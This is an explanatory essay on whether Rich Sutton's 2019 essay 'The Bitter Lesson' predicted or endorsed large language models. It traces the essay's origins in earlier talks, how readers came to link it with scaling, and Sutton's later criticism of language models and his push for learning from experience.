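# Did Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" predict or endorse large language models?

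## What does "The Bitter Lesson" say, and what does it leave out?

"The Bitter Lesson" is a short essay that the computer scientist Rich Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that researchers build from their own knowledge of a subject. Many readers credit him with predicting large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or take the essay as an argument for making those models bigger. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the essay "arguably foresaw the rise of extra-large language models" and that people who favour scaling such models love to cite it, although he thinks its thesis is overstated. Joy Buchanan, in Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, counts OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors among three pieces of evidence that Sutton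 was right about scaling.

People who connect the essay with language models may mean that it predicted them, that Sutton endorses them, or that they are an example of the lesson. The first claim depends on the essay's text and date, and the second on Sutton's opinions. The third could be true even if Sutton never had language models in mind and dislikes them now. Marcus's remark is about prediction, while Buchanan's evidence, strictly taken, bears only on whether language models are an example.

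Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, as a founding father of reinforcement learning and the inventor of many of its main techniques. Sutton is also an outspoken critic of language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), so the popular reading of his essay is surprising.

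A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. It learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, an early example, learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and developers usually train the model further afterwards. People wrote most of the text, so an LLM learns from human data, a term that also covers labels people attach to pictures and records of games people have played.

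In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that show the desired output, such as correctly labelled photographs. Pretraining works in much the same way, because the next word in the text serves as the right answer. OpenAI nevertheless called GPT-2 "unsupervised", the usual term when nobody has labelled the data by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and receives reward according to their results, but nobody shows it the right action. Search means using computation to try many possible moves or solutions and keep the best. Built-in knowledge is what researchers write into the design themselves, such as rules of thumb for chess or rules of grammar.

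### The argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and more broadly from the exponential fall in the cost of computation. He argues that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But available computation grows enormously over a span only slightly longer than a typical research project. If it doubles every two years, a three-year project ends with nearly three times the computation it began with. The increase is a factor of 32 after ten years and about a thousand after twenty. Methods that improve with computation benefit from this growth, whereas a hand-written rule contributes no more after twenty years than it did at first.

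Sutton concedes in his first paragraph that researchers could in principle both build knowledge into a system and work on methods that scale. He objects that in practice, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and people become committed to the approach they have invested in. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less able to benefit from more computation. He does not argue that hardware alone is enough. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that the field does need fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation.

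He rests the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress along this path levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation by search and learning.

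The lesson is bitter for researchers because success comes at the expense of the human-centred approach they preferred. Sutton offers four cases as evidence, with a paragraph on each, but gives no measurements, references or count of cases that went the other way. He generalises from history, much of which he lived through, so anyone who disagrees has to challenge his account of that history.

Sutton draws two lessons. The first is that general methods have great power when they keep improving even as the available computation becomes very large. He names two that seem to do so without limit, search and learning. The second is that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He argues that these belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless, and that researchers should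 build in only the "meta-methods", the general procedures by which a system can find and capture such complexity for itself. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. He adds that building in those discoveries makes it harder to see how discovering works.

### The four cases

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on special hardware. This approach succeeded over attempts to capture human understanding of the game's special structure. Sutton recalls that the researchers who favored those attempts were not good losers. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

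Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written notes on the essay, agrees that Deep Blue's 1997 win was a triumph of search, but says it was equally a triumph of expert chess knowledge and calls the system a hybrid. Some of that knowledge came from analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. Nielsen thinks the evidence over a longer period does favour Sutton. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing, starting from the rules and using no hand-engineered features.

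By Sutton's account, the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and all of it proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs applied search effectively at scale. He also credits self play, in which a program plays against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is. Self play requires no records of human games, but Sutton does not mention that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had used human data. According to the notes to an episode of Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* podcast, AlphaGo developer David Silver removed that data only for the successor, AlphaGo Zero, which overtook AlphaGo in under two days.

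The speech-recognition example begins with a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. The winners used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and use the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. These methods were more statistical and used much more computation. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

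In computer vision, early researchers thought of seeing as a search for edges, "generalized cylinders" (simple solids that could be combined into shapes), or SIFT features (a hand-designed way to describe distinctive points in an image). Neural networks displaced all of these. Sutton acknowledges that the networks kept a little built-in structure, namely convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image, and certain kinds of invariance, such as recognising an object anywhere in the frame. So even in his own examples, the winning system contains some human design, though much less than the system it replaced. Sutton told much the same story at MIT in May 2026, where, The Tech reported, he contrasted networks that learned their own image processing with ones into which people had programmed skills like edge detection.

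### What the essay contains about language

"The Bitter Lesson" does not treat language as a separate case. In one sentence of the paragraph on speech recognition, Sutton writes that the victory of the statistical methods gradually changed all of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, until "statistics and computation came to dominate the field". He is describing a past shift that took decades. Two sentences later, he attributes the dramatic improvement in speech recognition to deep learning's use of more computation "together with learning on huge training sets".

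Those two passages are the only textual support for linking the essay to language models in particular. Sutton names no language model, and he does not mention the transformer, the neural-network design published in 2017 that GPT-2 and its successors use. He also does not discuss predicting the next word, learning from internet text, or a single system that could handle many language tasks. To find LLMs in the essay, a reader must apply its general thesis and accept that a network that learns from text is a general method that scales with computation.

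Besides the terms of language modelling, "The Bitter Lesson" omits the words "supervised", "data" and even "reinforcement", though Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. He writes of "learning" without distinguishing between kinds, but his examples learn from different sources. A Go program that learns by self-play generates its own examples, while a speech recogniser with a huge training set learns from recordings of people, usually with transcripts that people supplied. Sutton praises both and never asks whether a system that learns from human data is thereby using human knowledge, which is the question behind much of the later argument over LLMs.

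### Where the lesson came from

Sutton had discussed human data publicly more than two years earlier. The essay grew out of a series of talks. One, at the University of British Columbia in February 2016, was on the field's "longest trend", towards cheaper computation and so a greater role for search, learning "and all things meta". It appears in Sutton's own list of the talks, which the Korean blogger fishpoint copied in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. By the time he spoke at the University of Toronto on 27 October 2016, "all things meta" had become "all things scalable", according to the abstract in the Fields Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*.

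Synced's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, a point-by-point summary of the Toronto talk, contains much of the later essay. According to the summary, Sutton argued that scalable methods win in the long run, that big search was the key to chess and Go, and that big datasets, more parameters and longer training were the key to recognising objects. This version had a separate entry for language, where he credited progress to statistical machine learning and big datasets. Unlike the essay, the talk also included a working definition of scalability, under which a method is scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it receives.

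Sutton then asked how scalable supervised learning is, and answered "Not so much". Neural networks had made the learning process itself largely scalable, but it was still limited by the need for people to provide training data. He judged classic reinforcement learning the same way. It needs no labels, but he thought it couldn't make good use of abundant computation because it learned only a policy (what to do in each situation) and a value function. He wanted learning at scale from ordinary experience, through interaction with the world and without a labelled training set, the way a child or an animal learns how the world works. He said this would be the most important advance in machine learning in the next twelve months, probably through deep reinforcement learning for long-term prediction, possibly through unsupervised learning. This is the closest thing to a concrete forecast in these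 early versions. The learner Sutton described gets its data by acting in the world, unlike a language model in pretraining, which learns from what people have written, although the words "prediction" and "unsupervised" might make a later reader think of GPT-2.

The 2019 essay omits this reservation about human-supplied data, so readers who know only the essay see its praise of huge training sets without the earlier warning that people have to fill them.

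Sutton first presented "The Bitter Lesson" publicly on 6 April 2018, according to the list of talks that fishpoint copied. He did so about half an hour into a talk on reinforcement learning and cognitive science at the Weinberg Symposium, held at the University of Michigan's Weinberg Institute for Cognitive Science. OpenAI announced the first GPT about two months later, on 11 June, in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018). GPT-2 followed on 14 February 2019, and Sutton published his essay 27 days later.

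The first GPT therefore cannot have prompted the lesson. GPT-2 might have prompted Sutton to write it up, since 27 days is enough time to write a page and a half, but the essay contains no trace of it. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked him in 2026 why he had written the essay in 2019, he said "it wasn't a particular response to the moment". It came from long experience of watching people try to make machines smart, and at least as much from the era of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote knowledge into programs as explicit symbols and rules, as from anything else. He recalled writing versions of it at least a year earlier. A recollection seven years later would be weak evidence alone, but the talks of 2016 and 2018 support it.

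## How did the essay come to be read as a prediction of language models, and was it one?

The connection between the essay and language models formed gradually. The first people to argue about "The Bitter Lesson" mostly argued about other things.

### The first replies

Six days after Sutton posted the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson*, which gave six reasons why he thought Sutton was wrong. His main example was image labelling. Convolutional networks are good at it, he wrote, because people design them to ignore an object's position. Making a network learn to do this would require many orders of magnitude more training. He argued that the networks do badly where people have built in too little. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, an error no person makes, because people know that stop signs are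 red. Brooks argued that labelling enough pictures to fix such errors is just another way of building knowledge in, and he called it "sleight of hand" to pretend otherwise.

Much of the rest of Brooks's case was about the resources that machine learning needed. Networks needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and chips were no longer improving at the old rate. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks did not mention language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 less than five weeks earlier.

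Other replies dealt with research strategy. Floris den Hengst defended work on practical applications because it had brought the field its datasets and funding. That spring, the newsletter issue *A Turing Award for deep learning*, from Dynamically Typed, summed up several weeks of debate as brute-force computation against human ingenuity. People who followed language research did notice the essay. Sebastian Ruder, who had co-written a 2018 paper on adapting language models to new tasks, made it a spotlight topic of his newsletter in *The Bitter Lesson, How to Write X, ML Events in 2019*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, later a leading advocate of scaling, gave it one line in *March 2019 News*, where he listed it under AI with the gloss "Compute Beats Clever" and said nothing there about language.

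### The citation trail

By October 2019, a group at Google had made the connection in a research paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019). They studied models that first learn from a large body of text and then adapt to particular tasks. To find the best way to use four times as much computation, they compared options that included training on larger batches of text, and training four separate models and combining their answers. They introduced this comparison with Sutton's lesson and wrote that recent results, including GPT-2's, suggested the lesson "may hold true for transfer learning in NLP" (natural language processing), since scaling up had repeatedly beaten more careful engineering. They cited Sutton for a general claim, alongside older work that included a 2016 paper on language modelling, and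 asked whether the claim held in their field. They did not credit him with foreseeing the recent results.

OpenAI's two best-known papers on scaling language models do not cite Sutton. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. They cite earlier work, including a 2017 study of scaling in deep learning and a 2001 paper by Michele Banko and Eric Brill on learning from very large collections of text. Four months later, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They justified its size by pointing to Kaplan's curves and to the growth of language models from 100 million weights in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, with improvements at each increase. The OpenAI researchers may well have read Sutton's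 essay, but their argument was based on measurements and did not depend on it.

One of them says he had reached the same view before the essay existed. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, is a co-author of both papers. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he described a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter little and that seven things matter a great deal:

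- the amount of computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable

Sutton put out "The Bitter Lesson" a couple of years later, Amodei said, and "the hypothesis is basically the same".

His dates are not quite consistent, because he also recalled that the first GPT had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Either date is earlier than Sutton's essay. This is a recollection, but it fits a graph of the growth in training computation that Amodei and colleagues published in 2018. So at least one leading advocate of scaling did not get the idea from "The Bitter Lesson", although Sutton had been giving talks on the theme since 2016. Amodei also said that his document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". He recalled that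 language models were then one line of work among many, along with robotics and the kind of reinforcement learning that had mastered Go.

The essay and the scaling of language models became nearly one idea in Gwern's writing about GPT-3. Gwern (2020), in *May 2020 News*, included a long commentary on the new model, which is now a separate essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, in its strong form, is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern writes of "the Bitter Lesson/scaling hypothesis", with a slash, as a single idea that now deserved major investment. (Gwern has revised the essay since, so that wording may be later than May 2020.)

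Yet Gwern does not credit Sutton with predicting GPT-3. Gwern answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did. Gwern credits only a few people with expecting something like it: Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Amodei.

In July 2020, the blog post *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (Beren, 2020) tested Sutton's thesis on language models. It objected that older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, modelled language far worse than transformers even when given substantially more computation and data. On this view, much of the progress came from inventing structures that could use the computation. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* reports hundreds of formal citations of Sutton's essay. It notes that DeepMind restated the principle in its 2022 paper on Gato, a single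 network trained on many kinds of task, and that another version appears in a Google paper on very large language models. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Google paper, had also worked on the October 2019 paper.

### The reading at full strength

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the essay had become "a bit of biblical text in frontier LLM circles". He reported that researchers routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically as computation is added, to judge whether it will work or is even worth trying. They take it for granted that LLMs meet this test, he wrote, because the scaling laws show them improving with computation. His account describes what people in the field now believe about LLMs, and it could be accurate whether or not Sutton foresaw them.

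The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton in September 2025 that people had used the essay to justify scaling up LLMs, because they thought LLMs were the only way anyone had found to apply enormous amounts of computation to learning about the world. Marcus wrote that month that the essay "arguably foresaw" very large language models, and he also called Sutton "the patron saint of scaling". He guessed that LLM enthusiasts' favourite line was the one about the great power of general methods that keep improving with more computation, and he thought it could be the rallying cry of the LLM revolution.

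That line does not mention language, and it covers search as much as learning. Part of the confusion comes from the word "scaling". Sutton wrote about any method that benefits from more computation. In LLM research, the word usually means making one kind of model larger and training it on more data. Joy Buchanan defines it this way in her 2026 rereading for Econlib, and Marcus paraphrases Sutton's thesis as the claim that progress "has always come from scaling, and never from hand engineering". A reader who applies the newer meaning to the 2019 essay will read it as a recommendation to build models like GPT-3.

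The word "predicted" has also come to be used more loosely. Buchanan went back to the essay partly to see what would seem prescient, and wrote that AlphaZero succeeded through scale and computation "just as Sutton predicted". But DeepMind had unveiled AlphaZero in 2017, more than a year before Sutton published the essay. She is describing a case that fits his thesis, as she does with GPT-3.

### Was it a prediction?

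A statement predicts an outcome only if it names or implies that outcome and some possible result would count against the statement. Sutton did not name language models, so he predicted their success only if it follows from his thesis.

The success of language models follows from Sutton's thesis only with several further assumptions. Predicting the next token would have to teach a network skills such as translation and arithmetic, the internet would have to contain enough text, and the computation would have to be affordable. None of this was obvious in 2019. Gwern had found the argument for pretraining "logically impeccable" but never convincing, and lists ways in which it could have failed. Learning the subtler parts of reasoning might have taken more text than exists, or the models might never have learned more than surface facts. They might also have needed an entirely different design.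 Gwern now thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense, while Beren thinks the transformer was essential. Sutton's thesis doesn't settle that question, and a forecaster in 2019 would have needed an answer before predicting that any particular system would succeed.

Amodei held what he regards as the same hypothesis and worked at the company that built the GPT models, but he still did not derive language models in particular from it. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing".

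Sutton's thesis is also hard to refute, because he set no deadline. If language models had stalled at the level of GPT-2, and the great success of the 2020s had been robots that learned by trial and error, readers would now be citing the essay as a prediction of those robots. They would have at least as much justification, since Sutton had said in 2016 that he wanted machines to learn from interaction with the world. The evidence would count against his thesis only if systems full of hand-built knowledge had stayed ahead as computation grew. That could have happened, so the thesis does make a claim, but the claim is about which family of methods wins, and many different futures would have satisfied it.

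Kaplan and colleagues took a much more specific risk. They wrote in January 2020 that they expected larger language models to "perform better and be more sample efficient than current models", which means learning more from each example. They also gave a formula. If N is the number of weights in a model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and the model has plenty of data, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) is

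L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5 per cent. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion weights. For a model of GPT-3's size, about 117 times larger, the formula implies a loss roughly 30 per cent lower.

Anyone with enough money could check this, and it could have turned out to be wrong. Gwern had suspected that the curves were already starting to bend and that going much beyond 100 billion weights might be hard to justify. But GPT-3's loss continued to follow the trend.

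Researchers cannot tell from a falling loss alone what a model will be able to do, so Brown and colleagues made a second forecast. GPT-2 could attempt a task from instructions or examples in its input, without further training, but it did so poorly, scoring 4 per cent on one set of questions. They thought it "plausible" that this ability would grow strongly with size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several, which matched or beat the best specially trained systems working without reference material. It still struggled on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These are forecasts about language models in the ordinary sense, because the results could have proved them wrong.

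Sutton's later remarks also count against the prediction reading, but not decisively. When Patel asked him in 2025 what had surprised him most in his time in AI, he began with large language models. He said the effectiveness of neural networks at language tasks "wasn't expected" and "Language seemed different." That would be an odd way to describe one's own prediction coming true. But he also said that AlphaGo had surprised him by how well it worked, and Go is one of the essay's main examples, so he can be surprised by how well an approach works even when he favoured it. He found both successes gratifying because simple general principles were winning. His remark that language seemed different is stronger evidence, since it suggests that he had not confidently extended his expectations to that field.

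Later in the interview, Sutton called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", the past 70 years, and said it need not apply to the next 70. Patel had asked whether hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again once there are millions of AIs that can do research as well as people, so Sutton was not disowning the essay's advice for 2019, but he was treating the lesson as a summary of the past. The essay's advice did rest on an expectation about the future, but only the broad one that computation would keep growing.

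The best case for the popular reading starts from that advice. Someone who applied it to language in March 2019 would have bet on large learned models over hand-built grammar, and would have been right. Part of that bet was already safe, since Sutton himself described the statistical takeover of language processing as a past event. People still disagreed about whether to keep enlarging general models such as GPT-2 or to work on more specialised designs. At a deep learning workshop the week before he replied to Sutton, Brooks had found attendees much more in favour of specialised structure. Sutton's advice supported enlarging general models, and for language it turned out to be good advice. Sutton deserves credit for that, but OpenAI made the specific bet on predicting internet text.

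## What has Sutton himself said about language models?

Sutton has praised language models, sometimes warmly, but for about a decade he has argued that machines should learn mainly from their own experience, a view he held before the models existed.

### From AlphaGo Zero to the "era of experience"

In October 2016, Sutton complained that supervised learning depends on people to supply its data. He was talking about labelled examples in general. By December 2017, he was "very excited" that DeepMind had greatly improved its Go program by removing human training data altogether, according to the host's notes on a public conversation at steve.blog. The wording is the host's, and Sutton had another reason to be pleased, since DeepMind had announced that June that he would co-lead its new office in Alberta. OpenAI's first GPT did not appear until six months later, so he cannot have been reacting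 against language models.

In 2021, about a year after GPT-3 was released, Sutton and three colleagues, including David Silver, published "Reward is enough". According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), they hypothesised that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. They counted language among those abilities, so on their view an agent could come to use language because it brings reward.

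Sutton was openly criticising the field's direction by October 2024. *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific advisor, describes a podcast episode in which he did so. He argued that the prevailing approach had made great strides but was now limiting progress because its systems could not keep adapting over the long term. He complained that researchers preferred to "focus on what they can do instead of noticing what they can't do".

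Sutton's fullest written statement came in April 2025, in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay he wrote with Silver, his former doctoral student. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents it as a successor to "The Bitter Lesson". Silver and Sutton argued that human data was approaching its limits as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents would have to generate better data by interacting with their surroundings. These agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and act on the world through more than text. Their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than human raters' opinions of their answers. They would plan and reason in ways that need not copy human thought.

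Silver and Sutton credited human data with the breadth of today's systems, which can attempt far more kinds of task than a Go program can. But they thought the field had lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself in exchange. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof also contains a pretrained language model, so the essay leaves room for a system that begins with human data and goes on to learn from experience. Sutton was much less friendly to that idea when he spoke for himself five months later.

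### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

Patel published his interview with Sutton on 26 September 2025. Sutton told him that language models are about "mimicking people, doing what people say you should do", and that reinforcement learning is about working out what to do. He used "experience" to mean a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout an agent's life. He described the agent's knowledge as expectations about that stream, such as what will happen if it does a certain thing, which it can check against what happens next. He said a language model's training data contains a situation and what some person did in it.

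Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a reasonable first guess that later experience can improve. Sutton disagreed. He said a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and a language model has no truth to compare it with. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, but in a language model's conversations, he said, "there's no definition of what the right thing to say is", and there is no feedback to provide one.

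Patel objected that next-token prediction is a prediction about what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, so it is the model's own action, and predicting it is different from predicting how the world will respond. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model what a user would probably reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but said it would not change if the user then replied differently. He also did not accept Patel's example of a model that notices, halfway through a mathematics problem, that its approach is failing and starts again.

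Patel and Sutton disagreed partly because they were describing a model at different stages. Patel's description fits pretraining, when the network's weights do change after a wrong guess. Sutton was mostly describing a model in use, whose weights stay fixed. They could agree on those facts and still disagree about whether a model learns about the world by predicting what people wrote about it. Patel thought a system could not imitate trillions of tokens of text without building a model of the world. Sutton thought it would learn what a person would say, which he considered different from learning about the world.

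They also disagreed about goals. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton said. "It doesn't change the world." A system that only predicts the tokens it receives doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

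Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted much of this, saying that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that "in some way" people give it that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to standard planning, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of a physical action by observing them. So in 2025 he had already allowed that reinforcement learning could give a language model a real goal in at least one field.

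Two phrases from the episode have since become associated with Sutton, but both are Patel's. "Dead end" appears in the episode's title, in Patel's introduction and in a chapter heading, but Sutton does not use it in the conversation. The Tech later attributed the phrase to him without saying where he had used it. His closest remark to Patel was that trying to get by without a goal was "exactly starting in the wrong place". The other phrase comes from Patel's description of Sutton's view, which was that LLMs are not "bitter lesson"-pilled.

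Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation and scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He then said that in some ways they are "a classic case of the bitter lesson", by which he meant an example of the approach it warns against. Adding more human knowledge improves the models, so it feels good to the people doing it, as it did to the builders of early chess programs. He expected that systems able to learn from experience would eventually do much better. If so, he said, that would be another instance of the lesson, with language models as the method that was overtaken.

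Patel replied that many supporters of LLMs also expect most future learning to come from experience but want to start from an LLM, and he asked why that was the wrong starting point. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle makes human knowledge a bad place to start, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", because people become locked into that approach and lose to those whose methods really scale. He said he was speculating about the psychology. He makes the same argument in the opening paragraph of "The Bitter Lesson". It rests on past cases, so it is a reason to doubt that an LLM is a good starting point, but it does not show that an LLM could not be one.

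Patel also appealed to human learning, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed with the account but called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". People were animals before they had language, he said, and if researchers understood a squirrel they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His belief that language is a thin layer on top of animal intelligence explains much of his attitude to LLMs, since it gives him little reason to be impressed by how well a machine uses language.

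His remaining argument was about learning on the job. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how one company works. Sutton said that the world is too big for anyone to put all this into a system in advance, though the dream of large language models is to teach the agent everything beforehand. A continual learner would store what it learned in its weights, whereas a language model has to keep such details in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

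### Had Sutton changed his mind?

Marcus responded to the interview with a post saying that "Even Turing Award Winner Rich Sutton has gotten off the bus". He said he was reacting to a tweet that summarised Sutton's remarks, and that he could have replaced Sutton's name in the summary with his own without changing another word. He counted Sutton among a series of leading researchers who had come to agree with the criticism of LLMs that Marcus began making in 2019. He also noted that Sutton puts more weight on reinforcement learning, while he himself prefers innate constraints and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

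Sutton replied on X that Marcus had never been alone, but saluted him for being the first to make the case against LLMs repeatedly. Marcus added an update to his post calling the reply "astonishingly gracious". Sutton's remark that Marcus was never alone suggests that he did not regard himself as a recent convert.

The earlier record supports Sutton. Marcus's only evidence that Sutton once backed language models, and so could have turned away from them, is "The Bitter Lesson", which does not mention them. Sutton had expressed doubts about human-supplied data in 2016, and he had criticised static learning systems eleven months before his interview with Patel.

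Sutton does seem to have broadened what he means by human knowledge, however. In the 2019 essay, he warns almost entirely against knowledge that researchers design into a system. By 2025 he was also counting the text a model learns from. He ends the essay by saying he wants agents that can discover things for themselves, which gives some basis for the broader meaning, but a reader in 2019 could easily have missed it. This makes it somewhat understandable that Marcus thought Sutton had changed his mind about language models, when he had long been a critic of them.

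### The lectures and speeches of 2025 and 2026

Sutton made the same argument to larger audiences over the following months. Harvey Mudd College's notice for his 4 December 2025 talk, *Thoughts on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that reliance on human-generated data inherently limits many current AI systems. The abstract of his talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *The Oak Architecture*, begins by saying that AI has become a huge industry and "to an extent it has lost its way". His remedy is OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent in which every component keeps learning. The agent sets itself smaller problems, learns behaviours that solve them, and builds a model of what those behaviours lead to.

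He gave a version of the talk at MIT on 13 May 2026. According to The Tech, he again described LLMs as both an example of his essay's thesis and a counterexample to it. He said only "We just have to see" about whether an opposing approach would replace them. His own alternative, OaK, needs networks that can keep learning reliably. He told the audience that "we don't have it yet", which was the main reason he could not show them large-scale examples. His prediction that something will overtake language models is therefore about systems that nobody has built at scale.

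Five days later, on 18 May, he posted a 26-word version of the bitter lesson on X. As he later recalled it for Sequoia Capital, the post begins "Don't be distracted by human knowledge" and then recommends methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, suggested that this meant scaling with computation "rather than scaling with data". Sutton replaced "data" with "human input". He doesn't object to large amounts of data if the agent can collect it itself.

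In a June speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton stated his position on language models more precisely than he had with Patel. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* quotes an old researchers' joke he applied to generative AI: the work is both novel and good, but the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He argued that when a model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the material it learned from, and that when the output goes beyond that material, the model cannot evaluate whether the new part is good.

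Sutton defined discovery as producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He saw this process in evolution, the scientific method, search and reinforcement learning. Language models produce plenty of variations, but a purely generative one does not evaluate them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". He still saw uses for such models, since a summary is not supposed to contain new facts, and an imitation can be valuable if it is faster or cheaper than the original.

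The evaluation can come from outside the model. A person can choose the best of several pictures, a proof checker can accept or reject a step, and a program can pass or fail its tests. Sutton said that some systems with such additional features are already "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples included AlphaGo, AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures), AlphaProof and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent).

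Those last two examples both have language models at their core. Sutton accepted that language models can make discoveries when they work with a goal and a reliable test, but not when they only imitate. This fits what he had told Patel about mathematical proofs and extends the concession to programming. Quoting him as saying that LLMs cannot discover anything therefore leaves out this part of the speech. His complaint about continual learning still stands, since a proof checker can flag a wrong step without permanently changing the model's weights.

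### Oak Lab and the Sequoia interview

On 13 July 2026 Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. He wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new company's goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A few days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Sutton said that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even 20 years, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

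Sutton now has a commercial interest in the failure of the approach he criticises, or at least in investors believing that it will reach its limits. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, he mentioned that he and his hosts had talked that day about investing. This interest cannot be the source of his opinions, which he was already expressing in 2016, but it is a reason to be more careful with his forecasts.

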